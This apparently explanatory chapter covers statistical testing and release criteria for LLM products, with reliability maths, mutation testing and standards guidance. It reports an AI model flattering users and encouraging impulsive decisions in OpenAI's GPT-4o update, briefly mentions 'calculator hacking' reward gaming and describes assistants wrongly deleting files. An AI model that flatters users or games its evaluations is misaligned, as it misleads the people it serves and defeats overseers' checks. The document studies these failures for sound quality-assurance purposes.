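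Without access to token probabilities, a team testing a coding assistant has to run each request many times to estimate its probability of failure, which is expensive. Running 1,000 requests 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, but 100 runs per request are too few to distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from zero for any single request. Stopping early on requests that seem safe would save some of the cost.

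### The argument from safety-critical software

Engineers faced the same problem before language models. In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing can't show that systems such as flight controls fail as rarely as required. A system that fails in only one of a billion 10-hour missions runs for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

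Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered two possible shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In data from one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six stages of repair. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

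The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program found many more joint failures than independence would predict. Testing can't rule out rare joint failures, because that would take as long as testing the whole system.

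The same mistake is easy to make with layers of protection in an AI product. If the assistant tries to delete the wrong file in 1 of 1,000 runs, and a second model misses 1 in 1,000 such attempts, multiplying the two rates suggests that a wrong deletion gets through in one in a million runs. But an ambiguous instruction could mislead both models, so the team has to measure how often they fail together.

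Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar argument in the same year. According to a summary by Zhao, Strigini and colleagues, some systems must be so reliable that demonstrating it through failure-free operation alone would take more testing than is feasible.

Most AI products have less demanding targets. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. For example, a system that gets one input a day and takes a tenth of a second per test would need about 1.3 years of testing to reach their target. The coding assistant's team can also run thousands of sessions in parallel, so cost and frequent new versions limit its testing more than time does. Ashmore (2014) replies in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and warns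 that teams that merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where measurement was practical.

Zhao and colleagues offer a more specific reply, which is to combine testing with earlier evidence. Suppose an assessor has confidence *θ* that a system meets a strict goal *ε*, and wants to show that its failure rate is below a looser limit *p*. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, assumes the worst case that fits this belief. After *n* clean runs, the confidence that the limit holds is at least

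*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

By the 3/*n* bound, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

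The team can use the same formula for the coding assistant, with a limit of 1 in 100,000 and a goal of 1 in 10 million. At 90% prior confidence, it needs about 75,000 clean runs instead of 300,000. At 10%, it needs about 520,000. A team could hardly justify 90% confidence in a language model's judgement about which files to delete, but it might for a few lines of ordinary code that block every deletion until the user approves it, because engineers can inspect and test such code by conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about simple safety systems in cars. Their method can't justify a claim stricter than the goal, however many clean runs the team collects.

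## Deciding that testing is sufficient for release

Earlier evidence can reduce the number of runs a team needs, but someone still has to decide when to stop testing and release the product. Suppose the coding assistant's team has run its 20-test array, which covers 100% of the 164 pairs of settings. That percentage is a coverage measure, which describes how much the tests have exercised. It becomes part of an adequacy criterion only when the team adopts a rule, such as "don't release until the tests cover every pair". The team also has to justify the rule, because a suite can cover every pair with tasks so easy that even a bad version of the assistant passes them.

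Release rules also set conditions on the results, such as a minimum pass rate. A team needs both kinds of condition, because a high pass rate is weak evidence if the suite is poor, and a thorough suite doesn't help if the team ignores the failures.

### The argument behind a release

A team that releases a product because tests found no unacceptable failures concludes that customers will rarely encounter such failures. That conclusion follows only if five premises are true.

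| Premise | Evidence that could support it | A case where it was false |
|---|---|---|
| The tested configurations include those customers will use | Usage logs, compared with the list of tested configurations | Anthropic's employees ran a different build of Claude Code from the public |
| The test inputs resemble real use or are deliberately harder | Replayed conversations; test tasks compared with a sample of real requests | LiteLLM tested its patch with single requests, while customers had long conversations |
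| The oracle would notice a failure | People's review of a sample of passes; deliberately planted defects | Anthropic's benchmarks missed errors that Claude corrected along the way |
| The sample is large enough | A calculation, made before the test, of the smallest problem it could detect | A routing fault in 0.8% of requests was too rare to stand out from noise |
| Nothing relevant changes afterwards | Fixed model versions, records of the requests sent, repeated live tests | A load-balancing change made the same routing fault up to 20 times as common |

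Harder inputs can replace realistic ones only if everything that fails in ordinary use also fails on the harder inputs. Wan and Wang's tests of image questions showed that this isn't always true.

Strong support for one premise can't make up for another that is false. Suppose a fault affects 20% of long tasks in resumed sessions. Seven of the array's 20 configurations resume a session, and 10 of the team's 50 tasks are long enough, so running every task once in each configuration produces 70 runs where the fault could occur. It affects about 14 of them, and if the grader catches half, the team sees about seven failures. But if the fault only wastes tokens and the grader only checks the finished code, the team sees no failures, even with ten times as many runs.

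The last premise is about the future, so no test before release can establish it. The team can limit the problem by recording which model version, system prompt and providers its approval covers, and retesting when any of them changes.

### Common criteria and how they fail

The simplest rule is a fixed pass threshold, such as 95% of tasks. A team can set it before testing and check it in seconds, but it treats every failure as equally bad. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that an app with 99% accuracy may pass even though the other 1% of its answers are dangerous. For the coding assistant, that 1% could be the tasks in which it deletes someone's work. Even a threshold of 100% can fail, as it did with LiteLLM's patch.

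Many teams instead require that the new version perform no worse than the current one. This avoids choosing a pass mark, but a test can miss a real drop. Suppose both versions pass the same number of the team's 50 tasks, with five tasks going from pass to fail and five from fail to pass. The 95% confidence interval for the difference still includes a drop of about 12 points. Claude Code's length limit passed this kind of check, and a broader evaluation later found a drop.

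A better version of the rule sets the largest acceptable drop in advance and requires a confidence interval that excludes any larger drop. Even then, ten releases that are each one point worse than the last may all pass while the product loses ten points, so the team should also compare each candidate with a fixed older version. Neither comparison will reveal a fault that all the versions share.

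Testing everything on a list is a useful criterion for known risks, but a product can meet it and still have a fault that isn't on the list, such as calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. A compliance practitioner writing in Corporate Compliance Insights similarly describes organisations that get good at proving they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk.

Another approach is to stop when testing yields few new kinds of failure. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard formula in statistics, puts a number on this:

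chance that the next run shows a new kind of failure ≈ (kinds of failure seen exactly once) / (number of runs)

If 1,000 runs revealed 14 kinds of failure, three of them only once, the chance that the next run will reveal a new kind is about 3 in 1,000. This estimate assumes that the next run comes from the same mix of tasks and configurations as the earlier ones. A team that keeps testing in the same way will eventually stop finding new failures, even if customers would soon find some. Anthropic's employees could have used Claude Code for many more weeks without seeing the deletion bug, because two experiments masked it. When new failures become rare, a team should therefore change its tests before treating the decline as a reason to release.

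### Planting defects to test the tests

A team can also plant faults to measure directly whether its test suite detects them. For ordinary code, this is called mutation testing. A program makes one small change to the code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and runs the suite. If a test fails, the suite has detected the fault. The program repeats this with many different changes, and the score is the share of planted faults that the suite detects.

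*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026) shows why the share of planted defects that tests detect can be more informative than coverage. Models from four companies, in ten configurations, wrote tests for 100 Python classes (units of code that combine data with the functions that use it). Each configuration was used with four different prompts, which made 40 combinations and 4,000 test suites. Median line coverage was 100% in all 40 combinations, so it couldn't rank them. The average share of planted defects detected ranged from 84% to 96%, and its correlation with line coverage was only 0.11. Longer suites tended to detect a smaller share.

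The correlation was low partly because most coverage scores were almost identical. The combination with the lowest average coverage (89%) also detected the smallest share of defects, so lower coverage was still a warning, but a score near 100% gave no further information.

The planted defects didn't produce a clear ranking either. Only 81 of 703 comparisons between combinations were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The scores also exclude suites that didn't run properly, so the top score of 96% covers only seven of the 100 classes. The setting is also narrower than product testing, because Al-Ahmad and colleagues studied unit tests of ordinary code, where each function has a definite correct result, and didn't test the behaviour of an AI product.

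The coding assistant's team could adapt the method by planting defects in a private copy of the product. It might delete a line of the system prompt, discard old reasoning after an hour of inactivity, send 1% of requests to a weaker model, or move system messages to the top of the prompt. It would also need to run the tests several times on the unmodified version, because a suite that fails every version would detect every planted defect.

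If the suite catches 16 of 20 planted defects, the score is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. Nobody knows whether the suite would also catch 80% of real faults, which may be subtler or of a different kind. The four misses may be more useful than the score, since each reveals a specific gap that the team can close.

A test suite can detect every defect planted by mutation testing even when the program is faulty. Mutation testing changes only existing code, so, like code coverage, it can't reveal a missing feature such as the absent check in Tambon and colleagues' example.

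### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a well-documented example of a release decision made on conflicting evidence. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had already updated its personality and helpfulness several times. OpenAI describes testing many small training changes separately and then combining them into one model. For this update, they included changes to how the model used memory, newer data and users' feedback.

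The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Their hands-on testing didn't explicitly cover sycophancy, although people at the company had discussed the risk for some time. No release evaluation measured it, and the safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users.

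OpenAI decided to launch because users had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. The company changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI initially thought the problem may have come from combining changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. The company believes the combined changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the update put too much weight on short-term feedback.

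The A/B test was poor evidence because people often like an answer that agrees with them, so good ratings were likely whether the model had become more helpful or merely more flattering. The same kind of rating had also helped train the model. A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have separated the two explanations. The testers' unease provided less data, but it came from the only check that could plausibly have detected the problem.

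That doesn't mean any tester should be able to veto a release. Experienced testers will often dislike something about a new model, and OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they have doubts about half of all releases, a veto would stop many good ones. The testers who were concerned about tone also didn't identify sycophancy as the problem.

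Under a sound release rule, the company would have paused to investigate the testers' doubts. The testers could have collected the replies that bothered them and described what those replies had in common. The company could then have given both versions the same 100 prompts, such as requests for an opinion on a bad business plan, and asked reviewers to pick the more flattering reply without knowing which version wrote it. If the versions were equally flattering, reviewers would pick the new one about 50 times, and the chance of their picking it 65 or more times would be only about 0.2%.

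Such a comparison might take a few days, a short delay for an update to a product that OpenAI says 500 million people used each week. It would probably have found the flattery, which was obvious within days of release, though it might have focused on the wrong aspect of tone. If it had found nothing, the company could have released the update with a record of the concern and a plan to watch for the problem.

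OpenAI has since promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. These commitments correct the main mistake, but they leave open how strong a doubt must be to block a launch. Without an agreed procedure for investigating doubts, the next decision could again depend on who argues best.

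### What Singapore's Starter Kit asks for

The Starter Kit gives more detailed advice on when an app is ready to launch. IMDA developed it using a testing pilot with more than 30 companies and comments from more than 60. It covers apps that generate text, such as customer service chatbots, and focuses on five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaked data and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. Methods for agents are still future work, so the kit covers only part of what the coding assistant does.

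Before testing, a team decides which risks matter for its app and sets a threshold for each. IMDA says no single threshold suits every app, because a mistake by a medical chatbot can do far more harm than one by a poetry app. If there is no obvious threshold, the team can compare the app with human performance, similar apps, the underlying model or the app's previous version.

Some risks need a "hard gate", a threshold that a product must meet however good its average score is. For known kinds of illegal content and high-stakes topics such as self-harm, the threshold is zero failures on the benchmark. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, uses both an average score and a hard gate. Its default threshold is 95% safe responses to 1,600 prompts, so an app could give 80 unsafe responses and still pass on the average. But a single failure of the most serious kind, such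 as harmful specialist advice, requires investigation and a fix whatever the total score.

After the tests, the team reads the failures instead of relying on the score. It can tighten a threshold if the remaining failures are worse than expected, or relax one if other safeguards make them harmless, but it has to document its evidence. Allowing changes after the results are known makes it easier to excuse a failure. The written record helps only if somebody other than the product's developers can question it.

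The kit suggests smaller samples, with at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. By the 3/*n* bound, 50 successes with no failures put the upper limit on the failure rate at 6%, and 200 put it at 1.5%. That may be enough for minor errors, but it can't show that a serious failure is rare. IMDA acknowledges that an app that passes a hard gate may still produce the forbidden content in unusual cases.

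A footnote says that about 10,000 prompts are enough to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. That number is too low. The chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts, even with a perfect oracle.

For teams that can't afford to repeat every test, the kit suggests running the full set once and repeating a smaller part, such as the prompts with borderline results. This is a reasonable way to save money, but it can miss intermittent failures. A prompt that fails 10% of the time will usually pass the first run, and if the answer looks good, the team won't run it again. Repeating a random sample of the clear passes as well would help.

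The kit also recommends retesting on a regular schedule, after users report new problems, and after significant changes to the model, system prompt or features. For a product like the coding assistant, such changes may happen several times a week.

### What NIST and ISO/IEC leave to the organisation

Current US guidance leaves the acceptable level of risk to the organisation. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework asks organisations to determine and document their own risk tolerances. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a NIST draft from August 2026, offers a four-stage method for designing an assessment around the organisation's own objectives. NIST has also drafted guidance on automated benchmarks, but acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The agency has published statistical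 methods for measuring the uncertainty of benchmark scores, but these don't determine how much uncertainty a team should accept.

International standards also start from risk. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) applies an existing series of software testing standards to AI and uses a system's risks to select tests. It includes measures of test coverage, but no general pass mark appears in its scope or list of clauses. The existing series has a process for completing testing and a section of the final report for evaluating whether testing is complete.

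More specific guidance may follow. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Infocomm Media Development Authority proposed International standard on quality assessment* (2026), IMDA proposed an international standard for generative text systems in April, with consistent methods for benchmarking and red teaming. A working group has prepared a draft that will include methods for interpreting results, according to ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI measurement bodies, published best practices for automated evaluations, but these explicitly leave out interpretation.

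These bodies reasonably avoid a universal number, since the same failure rate can be harmless in one product and unacceptable in another. But a company that sets its own threshold can choose one it already meets. Customers can judge the threshold only if the company publishes it with the test's size, the configurations covered and the remaining failures.

### Releasing in stages

A canary release or other gradual rollout adds evidence that tests can't fully supply, because real customers bring their own configurations and requests. It also reveals changes that happen after the tests. But it doesn't fix a bad oracle. OpenAI's A/B test, for example, was a small release to real users, and the company decided to launch partly because of its results.

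The benefit also depends on how quickly the team notices a problem. Suppose the coding assistant has a million sessions a day and a fault spoils one in 1,000. One in ten affected users complains, and the team needs 30 complaints to recognise the problem. Restoring the old version then takes another day.

| | Full release | Canary release to 1% of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiled sessions per day | 1,000 | 10 |
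| Time until 30 complaints | About 7 hours | 30 days |
| Spoiled sessions before the team recognises the fault | 300 | 300 |
| Spoiled sessions during the rollback | 1,000 | 10 |
| Total | 1,300 | 310 |

The canary release reduces the damage during the rollback, but only if it lasts long enough, because the team still needs to see the same number of failures to recognise the fault. A three-day canary would produce about three complaints, and the team would probably go ahead with the full release. Automatic monitoring that caught every spoiled session would detect 30 in the same three days, so monitoring and gradual rollout work better together.

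OpenAI completed its April rollout in two days and then monitored the model for two more. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people to the model's flattery, but it might have delayed discovery of the problem, since the first small group had mostly liked the model. The company would have needed to look for flattery directly.

A common objection to staged release is that it makes customers into test subjects, often without their knowledge. Companies can reply that a full release would expose even more people to the same faults. This reply is good only if the company has already done the testing it reasonably could, and isn't using staged release to avoid paying for tests. Even if only 1% of customers receive the release, a developer among them can still lose a day's work.

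Asking for volunteers answers part of the objection, and OpenAI said after the rollback that it would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase. But volunteers may be more experienced or more forgiving than other customers, so their reactions are a less reliable guide to everyone else's. A company can also tell people about the trial, let them switch back, and refund any costs a fault causes.

These measures work best when the harm is reversible. Restoring the old model prevents further flattering answers, but it can't undo a decision somebody has already made because of one. If a failure is severe, even one case may be unacceptable, and if it is also rare, it may not appear until after the canary has ended. If the assistant destroys a developer's only copy of a project in one of every 100,000 sessions, a canary with 10,000 sessions a day would have a case about every ten days, and the team would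 get its first warning only after a developer had lost a project.

The coding assistant's team could therefore choose its main protection according to what happens after a failure:

| Failure | Whether anyone can undo it | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations become too long | Yes, with a new version | Canary release and user ratings |
| Sessions use too many tokens | Yes, with a refund | Canary release with cost monitoring |
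| A bad edit to a file with a saved history | Usually, by restoring the file | Tests before release, then a canary |
| Deletion of the only copy of a file | No | Code that blocks deletion until the user approves, tested before any release |
| Publication of a secret key | Only partly, because someone may already have used it | Code that blocks publication, tested before any release |

The team can also change the product so that fewer failures are permanent. If the assistant saved a copy outside the project before changing or deleting a file, the developer could usually recover from a wrong deletion in a few minutes, and a canary release would be a much more reasonable way to look for cases that testing missed.
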